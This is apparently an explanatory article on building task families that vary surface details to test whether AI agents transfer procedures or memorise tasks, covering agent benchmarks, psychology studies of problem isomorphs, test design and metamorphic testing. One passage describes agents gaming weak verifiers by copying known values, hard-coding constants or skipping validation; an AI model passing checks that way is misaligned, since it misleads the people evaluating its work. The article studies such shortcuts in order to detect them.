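# Task families with controlled surface variation: testing whether AI agents transfer a procedure or memorise a task

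## What a task family is and what it is meant to show

A task family is a set of test tasks that require the same procedure but differ in surface details such as names, file formats, amount of data, noise, thresholds or wording. Researchers build these families to find out whether an AI agent that passes a test has learned a reusable procedure or memorised that particular test. Psychologists, designers of school tests and software testers used versions of this method before language models existed, and their results are directly relevant to how far we can trust it with agents.

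An agent here means a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line, files or a browser. It might open a file, run a command and use the output to choose its next step. Researchers measure how well agents do this with benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks. A task normally comes with a written instruction, an isolated computer environment containing the files the agent needs, and a verifier, which is a program that checks whether the agent did the task correctly, for instance by comparing cells in the agent's spreadsheet with known values. The success rate is the share of attempts that pass the verifier, so it can't be used alone to determine how the agent passed.

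Many agents can also load skills, which are saved packages of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, for use in later tasks. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the subject, likens skills to human procedural memory, which stores what to do under which conditions rather than facts. Without skills, an agent has to work out each procedure afresh. But a skill is only useful if it works beyond the task it came from, and many don't. *SoK* reports that skills agents generated for themselves lowered performance by 1.3 percentage points, because they encoded rules that were wrong or too specific. *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) argues that the key question for industrial users is whether procedural knowledge transfers beyond its original context.

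Suppose a task gives the agent a list of supplier invoices and a list of payments. The agent must match the two, find every difference above 50 euros and write a report. A second task gives the agent a hospital's drug orders and deliveries, in another file format and with a threshold of ten packs. The two tasks share a procedural core, meaning the operations a task requires and the order in which they depend on each other, without names, files or numbers. A surface change is one intended to leave that core unchanged, and a variant is a task made from another by one or more surface changes.

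Real task families differ in how much their members vary. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SKILLFLOW*, built 166 tasks in 20 families. The tasks in each family share a workflow skeleton (formally, a graph of operations), which is what remains after removing file names, business meaning and everything else specific to a field, so they can come from different lines of business. Lei, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *SkillEvolBench*, built 30 families of six tasks and define a family as "a recurring procedural capability rather than a topic label". By that definition, the invoices and the drug orders belong in the same family, but two tasks about invoices need not.

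Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026), in *Capture the Flags*, stay much closer to the original task. A capture-the-flag challenge is a security exercise in which the solver exploits a deliberate weakness in a program to recover a secret text, the flag. In one challenge, the agent gets an encrypted message and the short program that encrypted it by shifting each letter according to its position, and has to reverse the encryption. Honarvar and colleagues rewrite the program without changing its behaviour, by renaming variables or inserting code that never runs. This produces a family of 24 versions, including the original, that can all be solved by the same attack.

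### Three things called memorisation

The word "memorisation" covers three different faults in this field, and a given surface change will not expose them equally.

If a task and its solution were in a model's training data, which researchers call contamination, the model may reproduce the answer from memory. Honarvar and colleagues raise this concern about capture-the-flag benchmarks, since many of the challenges are public or come from public competitions. A variant can reveal a recalled answer only if it makes the old answer wrong, and renaming variables does not do that. None of the transformations in Honarvar and colleagues' tool replaces the flag, so a model that had memorised the flag could submit it for every version in the family.

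Alternatively, the agent may carry out real steps that depend on a familiar interface or layout. For example, it may add up the third column because the amounts have always been there. Such an agent has not stored an answer, and it may do well on hundreds of tasks that share the layout. Lei and colleagues point out that this easily happens when agents learn from their own work, because the record of an attempt mixes decisions worth repeating with incidental details, failed guesses and mistakes. A skill written from that record can include the incidental details. A test can detect this fault by moving the column, but not by changing only the amounts.

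The remaining fault is the shortcut, a way of passing the verifier without carrying out the procedure. If the verifier only compares one total with a known value, an agent that finds the value in a test file can copy it. This doesn't require memory, since an agent can find a shortcut the first time it sees a task, but people class it as memorisation because in both cases the agent passes without carrying out the procedure. Lei and colleagues give each family one task that has shortcuts good enough to pass a shallow check. They then add hidden tests and search the agent's files and record of actions for hard-coded constants, skipped validation and errors that the code catches and ignores. Without such checks, surface variation can easily miss a shortcut, because every variant has the same weak verifier.

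### The inference and its two assumptions

The reasoning from scores to conclusions is short.

1. The original task and its variant need the same procedural core.
2. An agent that has the procedure and uses it should therefore succeed on the variant about as often as on the original.
3. The agent succeeds less often on the variant.
4. So some of its successes on the original depended on something that the surface change took away.

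The surface gap is the success rate on the original tasks minus the success rate on their variants. An agent that passes 80% of the originals and 60% of the variants has a surface gap of 20 points, provided there are enough runs to rule out luck.

If an agent's score falls when the surface of a task changes, that is evidence that the agent depends on the surface. A steady score is weaker evidence that it has learned a procedure, since the cue it relies on may have survived the change, or the same shortcut may work across the whole family. How much weaker depends on which cues the designer thought to remove.

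Even in the direction that works, the argument needs two assumptions. One is that the core is unchanged, which is harder to ensure than it looks. If the invoice list changes from a spreadsheet to a scanned page, the agent has to recognise printed text before it can match anything, which is a new operation and arguably makes it a different task. Honarvar and colleagues guard against the worst failures by running each challenge's known solution on every version they generate, to confirm that it still works. But an agent that starts without that solution may still have to do work that the original version didn't require.

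The other assumption is that the variant is no harder than the original, and their results illustrate what happens when it fails. They ran 13 model configurations on families made from 16 challenges, chosen because strong models could already solve them reliably. The agents scored about 95% with redundant conditional statements in the code, 94% with redundant functions, and 88% with redundant loops. The score fell to 64% when all the insertions, including comments, were combined, and to 28% when a separate program scrambled the code by encrypting its text strings and compressing the result.

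An agent facing scrambled code has to unscramble it before it can read the program, and in the transcripts models write scripts to do so, mostly without success. Honarvar and colleagues attribute the fall in that last figure to the more sophisticated tool use that such versions demand. It would therefore be a mistake to apply the four steps mechanically and conclude from the figure that most of the agents' success had been memorisation. The high figures are the informative ones, because an agent that still succeeds about 95% of the time with junk code in the way was not relying much on the program's familiar shape.

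### Problem isomorphs and analogies

Psychologists encountered the problem of unequal difficulty in the 1970s. From 1974, John Hayes and Herbert Simon published a series of articles on disguised versions of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which one moves disks of different sizes between three pegs, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. They called the disguised versions isomorphs because every position and legal move in one has a counterpart in the other. *Processing Constraints and Problem Difficulty* (Kotovsky and Kushmerick, 1991) recounts the findings. In one version, three monsters of different sizes pass globes to each other. In another, the monsters keep their globes and change the globes' sizes. People took about twice as long to solve the second version. A later study with a wider range of disguises found ratios of up to 16 to 1, and the original disks and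 pegs were the easiest version.

A new story did not always make a puzzle harder. Replacing the missionaries and cannibals of another classic puzzle with elves and men made no measurable difference to solution times. Kotovsky and Kushmerick attributed the difficulty to how much the solver had to hold in mind while checking whether a move was legal. Someone passing a globe can compare the sizes as they are, but someone changing a globe has to imagine its new size before comparing. People spent most of their time in a slow exploratory phase that brought them no nearer to the goal, and this phase was longer in the harder versions. Once they had learned the rules well enough to plan two moves ahead, they finished at a similar speed whatever the story.

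None of this involved memorised answers, yet it would have produced a large surface gap. Language models have different limits from people, so the ratios do not carry over. But identical structure does not guarantee equal difficulty for models either, so evaluators have to measure the difficulty.

In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) studied whether people can carry a solution from one setting to another. They used the radiation problem, in which a patient has an inoperable tumour. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue they pass through, while weaker rays would harm neither. The solution is to send several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Before attempting the problem, some participants read a story about a general whose army cannot march on a fortress by a single road, because a large force would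 set off the mines. The general splits the army into small groups that converge on the fortress by different roads.

Of the people who read no story, 8% found the converging-rays solution. Of those who read the fortress story and heard that it might help, 76% did. A third group read a story in which the general splits up the troops in the same way, but to put on an impressive parade. In that group, 49% found the solution, although independent raters judged that the two stories suggested much the same solutions. So how closely the problems matched mattered, as well as the solution they shared.

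Gick and Holyoak then tested whether people would use the fortress story without a hint. Participants memorised it together with two irrelevant stories, supposedly for a test of recall, and then tried the radiation problem. When told that one of the stories might help, 11 of 12 (92%) solved it. Without the hint, 3 of 15 (20%) did, and 12 of those 15 said afterwards that using the stories had not occurred to them. Both groups remembered the fortress story equally well. The groups were small, but the difference in solution rates is hard to attribute to chance. In a further experiment with no irrelevant stories, 41% solved the problem without a hint when the story came first, and 35% did when it came partway through their attempts. Many of the rest solved it once they were given the hint.

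An agent's score may therefore fall even when it has the procedure, perhaps written down in its skill library, because it fails to notice that the new task calls for it. A company relying on the agent may not care whether the agent lacks the procedure or failed to notice that it applies, since the work goes wrong either way, but anyone trying to repair the agent should. They could find out by running the variants with and without a hint.

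### Test design and software testing

Designers of educational tests have terms for the assumption about difficulty. They often produce questions in bulk by filling in templates, a practice called automatic item generation, and they need to know which changes make a question harder. Gierl, Zhou and Alves, in *Developing a Taxonomy of Item Model Types to Promote Assessment Engineering*, distinguish radicals, the deep features of a question that alter its difficulty, from incidentals, the surface features that do not. A designer who wants interchangeable questions changes only incidentals. (Gierl and colleagues call those questions isomorphic and use "variant" for questions that differ in difficulty, which is nearly the reverse of how the word is used with agents.) In these terms, a surface change should alter only incidentals.

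Nobody can tell whether a feature is an incidental just by looking at it. *Automatic Item Generation Measurement Models Respecting the Stochastic Sampling Space* (2026) more cautiously defines incidentals as features "assumed not to influence" a question's difficulty. *Establishing Cognitive Item Models for Fair and Theory-Grounded Automatic Item Generation* tested such an assumption with 612 generated mathematics questions and data from 35,058 pupils in Luxembourg. The mental operations that the designers had built in accounted for most of the differences in difficulty, but the context of the question also had some influence. This result is fairly encouraging, but it took data from tens of thousands of pupils, and designers of agent benchmarks have at most a few dozen models to test their tasks on.

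Software testers arrived at the same method because often nobody knows the right answer to check a program against. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed making new tests from the ones a program has already passed. Take a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network of two-way roads. Checking that a route is the shortest is hard in a large network. But the distance must stay the same when the start and destination are swapped, so a program that returns a different distance has a fault. *Metamorphic Testing in Autonomous System Simulations* (2022) defines a metamorphic relation as a necessary property of a program over several inputs and their outputs. Violating the relation therefore proves that the program has a fault, though a program that satisfies it may still be incorrect.

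Another of their examples comes very close to the reasoning behind task families. A program searches for a number in the sorted list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40 by repeatedly halving the list. Because of a small bug, it skips one entry too many whenever it moves to the upper half. It correctly finds 25 at position 6 but fails to find the neighbouring entries, 18 and 40. The program got 25 right using a faulty procedure, and only closely related questions could reveal the fault.

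A single broken relation shows that such a program is faulty, because correct code finds 18 as reliably as 25. But an agent with a sound procedure may still fail a variant through bad luck or because the variant is harder. Honarvar and colleagues, whose rewriting rules draw on methods for testing compilers, therefore ran every version of every challenge five times with each model configuration.

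## Fixing the procedure that a family shares

Before designers vary a task, they have to decide what must stay the same and state it precisely enough for someone else to check. Some write down the steps, some write down only the goal, and others make only changes that provably preserve the procedure. The SkillFlow benchmark is based on the most detailed description of the steps.

### A task as a graph

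Zhao and colleagues call the shared procedure a Domain-Agnostic Execution Flow. They first describe a single task as a graph with four parts:

*T* = (*V*, *E*, *λ*, *γ*)

*V* is the set of operations the agent has to perform. *E* is the set of dependencies between them, written as ordered pairs, so that (*a*, *b*) means *a* must come before *b*. *λ* gives each operation a general type, such as "read" or "compare". *γ* ties each operation to the particular files, fields and business objects of this task. Deleting *γ* leaves the shared procedure:

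*F* = (*V*<sub>F</sub>, *E*<sub>F</sub>, *λ*<sub>F</sub>)

On this definition, two tasks share a procedure if they have the same graph once *γ* is gone.

In the stock-replenishment family, the agent works out which products a business needs to reorder. The tasks cover bakery goods, beauty products, frozen meals, pet supplies and snacks, among others, and all follow the same seven steps.

| Step | Operation type (*λ*) | What the agent does |
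|---|---|---|
| 1 | read | Reads the data on stock and on goods in transit |
| 2 | extract | Picks out the products in question |
| 3 | filter | Removes duplicate and invalid rows |
| 4 | align | Matches the product master data with expected arrivals |
| 5 | compute | Works out how long stock will last and when a shortage will start |
| 6 | compare | Compares the results with the replenishment thresholds |
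| 7 | output | Writes a sheet of details and a sheet of actions |

Each step depends on the one before it, so *E* consists of the six pairs (1, 2), (2, 3) and so on up to (6, 7). Suppose a bakery has 40 loaves, sells 16 a day and expects a delivery in four days. The loaves will last two and a half days, so they will run out before the delivery. If the rule is to reorder whenever stock will last less than three days, the agent must reorder. A pet shop might have 900 bags of food, sell 30 a day and reorder whenever stock will last less than 40 days. The two tasks have different products, quantities and file names but the same graph.

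### How annotators draw and accept a graph

An annotator starts from an existing task and breaks it into five to eight operations. Each operation gets one of twelve fixed labels: read, extract, retrieve, normalize, filter, align, compute, compare, detect, update, validate or output. Dependencies run only from earlier operations to later ones. Where two operations can run in parallel, the annotator connects both to the same later operation. The annotator must also justify the choice of labels in a sentence. Zhao and colleagues then remove any remaining task-specific content, standardise the labels and state which of seven types of change the family allows.

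Two experts independently annotate each candidate task as a graph. Each then checks the other's division into steps, labels and dependencies against their own judgement. Zhao and colleagues discard a task as having no stable workflow unless both experts find the two graphs consistent. They began with 64 tasks, kept 30 graphs after this and other checks, and ended up with 20 families.

Once a family's tasks exist, human reviewers apply a rule with four parts:

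- The tasks use the same core types of operation.
- The operations depend on each other in the same pattern.
- The tasks differ only in domain entities, file formats, noise, scale or the phrasing of instructions.
- A procedure learned on earlier tasks could plausibly transfer to later ones.

The last condition is a little circular because the benchmark is meant to test whether procedures transfer. However, the condition concerns what reviewers expect, while the benchmark measures what agents do.

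The two-expert screening is weaker than it may sound. People can divide the same procedure into steps in several reasonable ways, and an expert who sees a colleague's sensible alternative can easily call it consistent. Measuring the agreement would be more informative. The usual statistic for two annotators, Cohen's kappa, compares the observed rate of agreement *p*<sub>o</sub> with the rate *p*<sub>e</sub> that chance alone would produce:

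*κ* = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>)

If two annotators choose the same label 80% of the time and would have done so 40% of the time by chance, kappa is about 0.67. The correction for chance matters here because all 20 published flows begin with "read" and end with "output", so any two annotators will probably agree on those two labels without thinking much about the task. Zhao and colleagues don't report an agreement coefficient or say how many candidates failed the screening.

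Annotators may not agree perfectly on the labels. The definition of "retrieve" lists retrieving target entries, audit fields and placeholders as examples, but the catalogue of families labels the operations on all three "extract". If the designers use two labels for what looks like the same operation, two annotators might well do so too. Disagreement would matter because the labels are supposed to help decide whether two tasks share a procedure.

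The double annotation also covers only the starting tasks. Reviewers check the other members of a family against an existing graph, so they know what they ought to find. A more convincing test would be to give annotators finished tasks from several families, without naming the families, and see whether they draw matching graphs for tasks from the same family.

### How much twelve labels can distinguish

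Zhao and colleagues deliberately made the labels coarse so that they would describe roles an operation can play in many fields. The drawback becomes clear when one compares the published flows of different families by their labels alone.

One family analyses investment managers' quarterly disclosures of their holdings. Another combines stock planning with financial records, and another builds summary tables from sales catalogues and transactions. All three follow the same sequence: read, extract, normalize, align, compute, compare, output. A family that correlates the revenues of different industries follows it too, but with a second "compute". Filling in Korean document templates and tidying the titles in PowerPoint slides also share a sequence: read, extract, normalize, update, validate, output. The replenishment sequence differs from the one for monthly financial workbooks only in the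 last step, which is "update and output" for the workbooks.

These are different jobs, and learning to make slide titles uniform teaches an agent little about filling in Korean forms. The catalogue shows each flow as a simple chain, so the full graphs could still differ in their dependencies. But the families seem more likely to differ in the short phrases after the labels, such as "compute coverage and shortage timing" and "compute rolling balances". Zhao and colleagues removed duplicate flows, so they presumably looked at those phrases too.

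If the shared procedure is only the graph of labels and dependencies, it is too loose to tell the benchmark's own families apart. If it also includes the phrases, the important decision is how general to make them, which no annotation rule covers. For example, "compute shortage timing" would exclude most finance tasks, while "compute the target quantity" would include them.

The tasks within a family probably still resemble each other much more than the graph test requires, because each family grew out of one starting task. The test is easy to pass, so passing it is weak evidence of a shared procedure.

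A coarse label can also hide differences inside a family. "Compute" covers formulas, aggregation, scoring, planning and repeated updates, so a whole loop can fit into one operation even though the graph may not contain a cycle. If the bakery had to throw away loaves after two days, its agent would need to track the age of the stock and subtract what will go stale. The pet shop's agent never has to do this, but both tasks would still have a single "compute" at step 5.

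### Difficulty as a surface change

Zhao and colleagues permit changes in the level of difficulty. Designers may add scenario branches, exception rules and harder chains of reconciliation, and may change thresholds and other constraints. Neither difficulty nor thresholds are listed among the differences that the four-part membership rule allows, so the two lists don't quite match.

Changing a threshold from three days to 40 is usually harmless, but adding a branch is more serious. Suppose a supplier refuses orders below 200 units, so the agent has to combine small orders or postpone them. An agent that had learned the original procedure perfectly would have no step for this. The procedure now requires more operations, so by any ordinary reading its core has changed. Yet the graph can stay the same, because its edges record only which operation depends on which and cannot express "do this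 only if". In test design, a feature that alters difficulty is called a radical, and the extra branch is a radical on a list that should contain only incidentals.

The added difficulty of later tasks only slightly weakens the main comparison in SkillFlow, because Zhao and colleagues run each model on the same tasks with and without a library of skills. However, subtracting the success rate on a family's late tasks from the rate on its early ones would not reliably measure a surface gap. Zhao and colleagues order the tasks so that later ones are not easier, so a falling score could simply reflect the greater difficulty of the later tasks.

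### Fixing the goal or the skill

Designers can avoid arguments about how to divide a procedure by fixing only what the agent must achieve. *Socratic Skill Learning* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this in SkillTransferBench, which has 35 families and 408 tasks. Each family has a public specification of its fixed goal and the ways its tasks may differ, which the agent can read while it practises on the anchor task.

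Tasks in a family can share a goal but require different steps. In one family, the agent always has to reconstruct a database's data from its write-ahead log, a file in which the database program records changes before copying them into the main file. The encoding of the log, the damage to the files and the depth of the recovery can all vary. The agent has to decode the log if the encoding is unfamiliar, and if records are damaged, it has to work out which of them to trust.

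Another family uses jq, a command-line tool for processing structured data. Its tasks variously require selecting, ordering, reshaping, normalising or aggregating records. Under SkillFlow's definitions, these would be different operations, so the tasks would probably not form a family. Both ways of grouping tasks are reasonable. A high score on held-out jq tasks would suggest a broader ability than repeating one sequence of steps, but a low score would be harder to interpret, because the agent may never have practised the operation it needed.

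Zhu and colleagues accept a family only if it has a stable invariant, clear requirements and tests that always give the same verdict on the same result. An expert other than the author reviews each task, and the reference solutions pass all 2,807 checks. This is good evidence that every task is solvable and that its tests fit its instructions. However, each task has its own reference solution, so the checks don't show that one procedure works for the whole family. A sceptical reader can still use the public specification to pick out changes that seem to go beyond the surface.

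Lei and colleagues also leave the steps open. They describe each SkillEvolBench family's "latent procedure" in a paragraph of prose. One paragraph describes collecting all the records from a web service that delivers them in numbered pages. The family's first task fits this description well. In the second, the service uses cursors, markers that tell it where the next page should start, so counting through page numbers no longer works. In the third, new records arrive during the download, and an agent that counts through the pages may miss some records or collect others twice.

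Lei and colleagues make the second task depart from the description to expose a missing part of the skill and see whether agents revise what they have written. But they define the third task as one that changes the surface form and preserves the procedure, and coping with records that arrive midway looks like a new requirement. The family about retrying failed requests has a similar problem. Its description covers a simple retry after a fixed delay, but its third task involves requests that could take effect twice, so the agent has to attach a key that identifies repeats. An agent that fails there may have memorised the surface of the earlier tasks, or it may never have learned about duplicate requests. Lei and colleagues review every family by hand, but this is a weak guarantee that the procedure stays constant.

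*SkillLearnBench* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) adds a test of behaviour. Its 100 instances of 20 tasks vary in input data, numbers and wording, but the same human-written skill must apply to every instance of a task. On each instance, an agent with that skill had to succeed at least once, and an agent without it had to fail at least five of ten runs. In the main experiments, a fixed agent succeeded on about 10% of instances without skills and about 75% with the human-written ones. Selecting instances that agents tend to fail unaided accounts for some of that difference, but the difference is large enough to suggest that the written procedures account for much of it.

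This is better evidence of a shared procedure than two experts approving each other's graphs, because the procedure exists as a text and an agent has used it on every instance. But a single success is a lenient requirement. Zhong and colleagues also allow a stronger model to do the checking, and it might fill gaps in the skill from its own knowledge. A skill could also contain separate instructions for separate instances. Requiring the skill to be short, and the same agent to have a high success rate with it on every instance, would solve most of these problems.

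### Cores preserved by construction

Designers can prove in advance that some simple changes leave the problem intact, so they don't need to rely on anyone's judgement for those. Such proofs cover only a narrow range of changes. A designer can prove that renaming a variable doesn't change what a program does, but nobody has a proof that matching supplier invoices takes the same procedure as matching hospital drug orders.

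Logic gives the cleanest case. If Ann is taller than Bob and Bob is taller than Carl, then Ann is taller than Carl. Replace "Ann" with "Dora" throughout, and the same conclusion follows about Dora. *LGMT* (2026), a method for testing logical reasoning in language models, writes this as

(Γ, *q*) → (Γ, *q*)[*c* := *c*′]

where Γ stands for the premises, *q* for the statement to judge, and *c*′ for the new name of object *c*. The guarantee holds only if the replacement reaches every occurrence and the new name is not already in use. Renaming Ann to "Carl" would merge two people and leave Carl both taller and shorter than Bob. A program can check for such collisions. In *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), a language model proposes new names for the variables in a mathematics problem, and a fixed program rejects any name that the problem already contains.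 Constants such as π keep their names.

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to puzzles about trains. It renames the trains and their cars but keeps the colours and other attributes, so any rule about the attributes stays valid. This guarantee is about as strong as one can be, but it covers only one kind of logic puzzle.

A similar argument applies to programs. When Honarvar and colleagues insert a redundant loop into a security challenge, its outermost condition is always false or its range is always empty, so the code inside never runs. The condition can be complicated enough that a reader has to work to see this. They dropped challenges where they couldn't check the result by running the known solution. They kept 14 of the 19 suitable challenges in one collection. The other five had deliberate syntax errors that their tool couldn't process,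 or a known solution that was faulty or wasn't a program.

Such proofs don't cover the work of finding the solution, as the scrambled code showed, and renaming can even make a task impossible. *ALIAS* (2026) tests models on writing specifications in TLA+, a formal language for describing how a system should behave. A configuration file tells the checking program which named parts of the specification to check. In one task, the file refers to "TypeOK" and "BarrierProperty", but the description given to the model mentions neither. A model might guess "TypeOK", which is a common convention. After renaming, the file refers to two random strings that no model could guess, so even a correct specification fails, although the renaming preserved the task's logic. Designers who rename things have to check that the agent can see every name the verifier requires.

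*What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to agents' tools. It renames the actions but leaves their effects, the tasks and the environment's replies unchanged. It also keeps the written description of each action, so the agent can look up what an unfamiliar name does. The same sequence of actions therefore still solves each task, once the agent substitutes the new names.

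Gu and colleagues then checked whether the renaming made the tasks harder, using models they had not trained on recorded solutions to those tasks. In most environments, scores rose or fell only slightly. The exceptions included a simulated online shop, where GPT-5-mini's score fell from 36.2 with the original names to 1.25 under one of the two renamings, while the older GPT-3.5's score rose from 46 to 50.5. The renaming left the required steps unchanged, so the procedure can't explain GPT-5-mini's drop. The model may have relied on the familiar names, or it may have had trouble with the new ones for some unrelated reason. Reading the transcripts could show which.

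## What is changed from task to task

Renaming is one of the mildest changes a designer can make to a task. In SkillFlow, Zhao and colleagues allow seven types of change within a family, several of them much larger than renaming. The agent may have to read a scanned page instead of a spreadsheet, handle many more rows or follow extra exceptions.

To predict what an edit can reveal, it helps to know whether it changes the correct answer and whether it changes the amount of work. If the answer stays the same, an agent that has memorised it will still pass. If the amount of work changes, an agent with a sound procedure may fail for reasons unrelated to memory. The best edit for catching memorised answers therefore changes the answer but keeps the amount of work the same. The edits in the table come from Zhao and colleagues, who don't sort them in this way.

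| Type of change | What the designer edits | Does the correct answer change? | Does the amount of work change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain entities | Business objects, field names, departments | Only if the answer contains the names | Not from renaming alone, but a new line of business can bring new rules |
| File format | Spreadsheet, CSV, JSON, PDF, scanned image | No | Often |
| Data scale | Rows, time periods, scenarios, files to combine | Usually | Yes, but much less if the agent can write a program |
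| Noise and quality | Missing values, misspelt headers, poor scans, distractors | Not if the agent can restore the original data | Yes |
| Constraints | Thresholds, policy rules, tolerances | Only if some item falls on the other side of the new rule | Hardly |
| Instruction wording | Phrasing, order, presentation | No | Hardly, unless the edit adds or hides information |
| Difficulty | Exceptions, branches, bookkeeping | Usually | Yes, intentionally |

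Only the constraints row comes close to the ideal. Replacing the figures in the data with others of the same kind would do at least as well, but the list has no separate entry for it.

### An invented example

Suppose a shop has 120 units of a product and uses 15 a day. Its cover, the number of days the stock will last, is 120 ÷ 15 = 8 days. The rule is to reorder when cover falls below 10 days, so the correct answer is "reorder". The table shows five edits to this invented task. The last three versions each add one edit to the version with the seven-day threshold.

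| Version | Cover | Threshold | Correct answer | Result of repeating "reorder" | New ability the agent needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 days | 10 days | Reorder | Pass | – |
| Goods renamed | 8 days | 10 days | Reorder | Pass | None |
| New threshold | 8 days | 7 days | Don't reorder | Fail | None |
| Scanned PDF | 8 days | 7 days | Don't reorder | Fail | Reading figures from an image |
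| 5,000 more rows | 8 days | 7 days | Don't reorder | Fail | Finding the right rows in a large table |
| Duplicate records | 8 days | 7 days | Don't reorder | Fail | Recognising repeated records |

Renaming the goods can't expose a memorised answer, while the new threshold does so without asking anything new of the agent.

An agent with a sound procedure can still fail the scanned version. If it misreads the daily use as 18, it will calculate a cover of 6.7 days and wrongly reorder. If it misreads it as 16, it will calculate 7.5 days and still get the right answer. A failure could therefore come from misreading the scan, and the designer would have to check the agent's intermediate figures to find out.

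The 5,000 extra rows are for other products, so they don't affect the answer. An agent that filters the table with a short program does almost no extra work, but one that reads from top to bottom may lose its place.

The effect of duplicates depends on which records the designer copies. If the stock record appears twice and the agent adds the two, it will calculate 240 units and 16 days of cover, and still correctly answer "don't reorder". If the sales records appear twice and the agent counts both copies, it will calculate daily use of 30 units and four days of cover, and answer wrongly. Duplicating only the stock record would therefore not show whether agents check for duplicates.

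A yes-or-no answer is also too easy to guess. A real task should ask for the cover in days as well. All six versions have a cover of eight days, so the designer would have to change the stock or the daily use to catch an agent that has memorised that figure.

### New names and settings

When designers change the domain entities, they might replace vendors with patients or warehouses, and stock holdings with clinical measurements. An agent that has memorised a list of product names as its answer will fail. An agent using a skill written to look for a column named "SKU" (a retailer's product code) will also fail if the equivalent column in a hospital's file has a different name.

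A new setting usually changes more than the names. One SkillFlow family has the agent build pay models for orchestras, universities, property firms, airlines and construction teams. An airline might pay pilots by the hours they fly, while an orchestra might pay players for each rehearsal and concert. If the task includes such rules, the agent needs a different formula, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean that it relied on the old names. The score may also be lower because the model knows less about orchestras than about airlines.

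A designer who wants to know whether names matter should change only the names, as researchers do when they rename the variables in a program or the tools an agent can use. Moving the whole task to another line of business is closer to what users care about, since they want skills that transfer. But it changes several things at once, so a drop in the score is hard to explain.

### Thresholds and other rules

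Changing the threshold can catch two kinds of memorisation. An agent that has stored the answer will repeat it. An agent will apply the wrong rule if it has stored "reorder below 10 days" in a skill instead of "reorder below the threshold in the request". The second case is arguably more worrying because the agent's calculation will look careful even though the result is wrong.

The edit works only if something in the data lies between the old threshold and the new one. Suppose a company has 200 products, and six have between seven and ten days of cover. Lowering the threshold from ten days to seven changes the verdict on only those six, so the old answers would still be right for 97% of the products. A verifier that requires every verdict to be correct will catch an agent that repeats the old answers, but one that accepts 95% will not.

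Threshold edits also have side effects. A looser threshold puts more products on the reorder list, so the agent has more rows to write. If a product's cover exactly equals the new threshold, the agent has to notice whether the rule is "below" or "at most". Zhao and colleagues put validation tolerances in the same category, and a tighter tolerance can turn a harmless rounding difference into a failure.

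There is little evidence on the effect of changing only the numbers in a task. In SkillLearnBench, Zhong and colleagues vary the numbers along with the data and the wording, so their results don't isolate the effect of the numbers. This gap is unfortunate because a designer can change a threshold in seconds and calculate the new answer with the existing solution.

### File format

Changing the format should detect agents that depend on a familiar layout, but not those that have memorised the answer. Experiments have produced very different estimates of how much format matters.

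In *Not as Sweet by Another Name*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found large effects from changing the file format. They put the same content into plain text, Markdown (text with simple formatting marks), JSON (labelled fields) and CSV (rows with commas between the values), then uploaded the files to document services from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba. They used 250 cases from each of four datasets and ran each file three times on each service, for a total of 48,000 runs.

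On average, the decision differed between at least two formats in 41% of cases. In one case, the service had to decide which of two patients should get priority. Given a text file, it found that neither patient's condition was more urgent and ranked them equally, but given the CSV version, it put one patient first based on details about their employment.

On a dataset of health and demographic records, average accuracy was 93% with plain text and 68% with CSV. The effect depended heavily on the service. On medical exam questions, OpenAI's service scored 52 points lower with CSV than with plain text and Google's scored one point lower, while Alibaba's scored slightly higher. But on the health and demographic records, Alibaba's service scored 56 points lower with CSV.

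Some of the 41% probably has nothing to do with format. The services often gave different decisions when given the same file again, even though Zhang and colleagues used the setting meant to minimise randomness. In the worst combination, only 11% of cases got the same decision in all three runs. The falls in accuracy are harder to dismiss, but the models were fairly old. CSV is also a strange format for an exam question, because splitting a paragraph about a patient among several cells changes more than the file format.

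Average accuracy can also hide the effect of changing the format. On the exam questions, Anthropic's service scored 55% with Markdown and 57% with JSON, yet its decisions differed between the two formats in 16% of cases. Some answers became right and others became wrong, and the changes nearly cancelled out.

*Structured Context Engineering for File-Native Agentic Systems* (McMillan, 2026) found much smaller effects with agents that could search the files themselves. The agents had to write database queries, using files that described the database's structure. McMillan wrote these files in Markdown, JSON, YAML (an indented list of fields) and a compact format called TOON. Average accuracy across 11 models ranged only from 72.3% to 75.4%, and the differences between formats were not statistically significant.

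Individual models varied more. GPT-5.2's best and worst formats were 1.8 points apart, while Llama 4 Maverick scored 71% with Markdown and 51% with JSON. But the main experiment had only roughly 100 runs for each combination of model, format and way of supplying the description. A ten-point gap between the best and worst of four formats could well be due to chance with so few runs, though Llama's 20-point gap probably isn't.

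Changing the file format can affect how much work an agent does as well as its accuracy. TOON files were about 25% smaller than YAML files, but agents used 38% more tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) when working with them. Some models searched for patterns from formats they knew before discovering how TOON marks a table. In the worst case, Claude Haiku 4.5 needed 16 searches to find something it found in three with YAML. This looks like reliance on familiar surface features, which a success rate would not show if the agent eventually succeeded.

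The two experiments are compatible because the files reached the models in different ways. McMillan's agents could open every file with the same tools and try again when a search failed. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, each provider's software converted the uploaded file before the model worked on it, so the format could change what the model received. In a task family, a format edit therefore tests the whole chain of software as well as the model. Neither experiment included scanned pages, which also require the agent to recognise the characters, so McMillan's reassuring result may not extend to them.

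### Data scale

An agent that has memorised the answer to a small task will usually fail when the designer adds data, because totals and lists change. An agent may also fail because it has learned habits that suit small files, such as reading everything before it starts. But agents without such habits can fail too.

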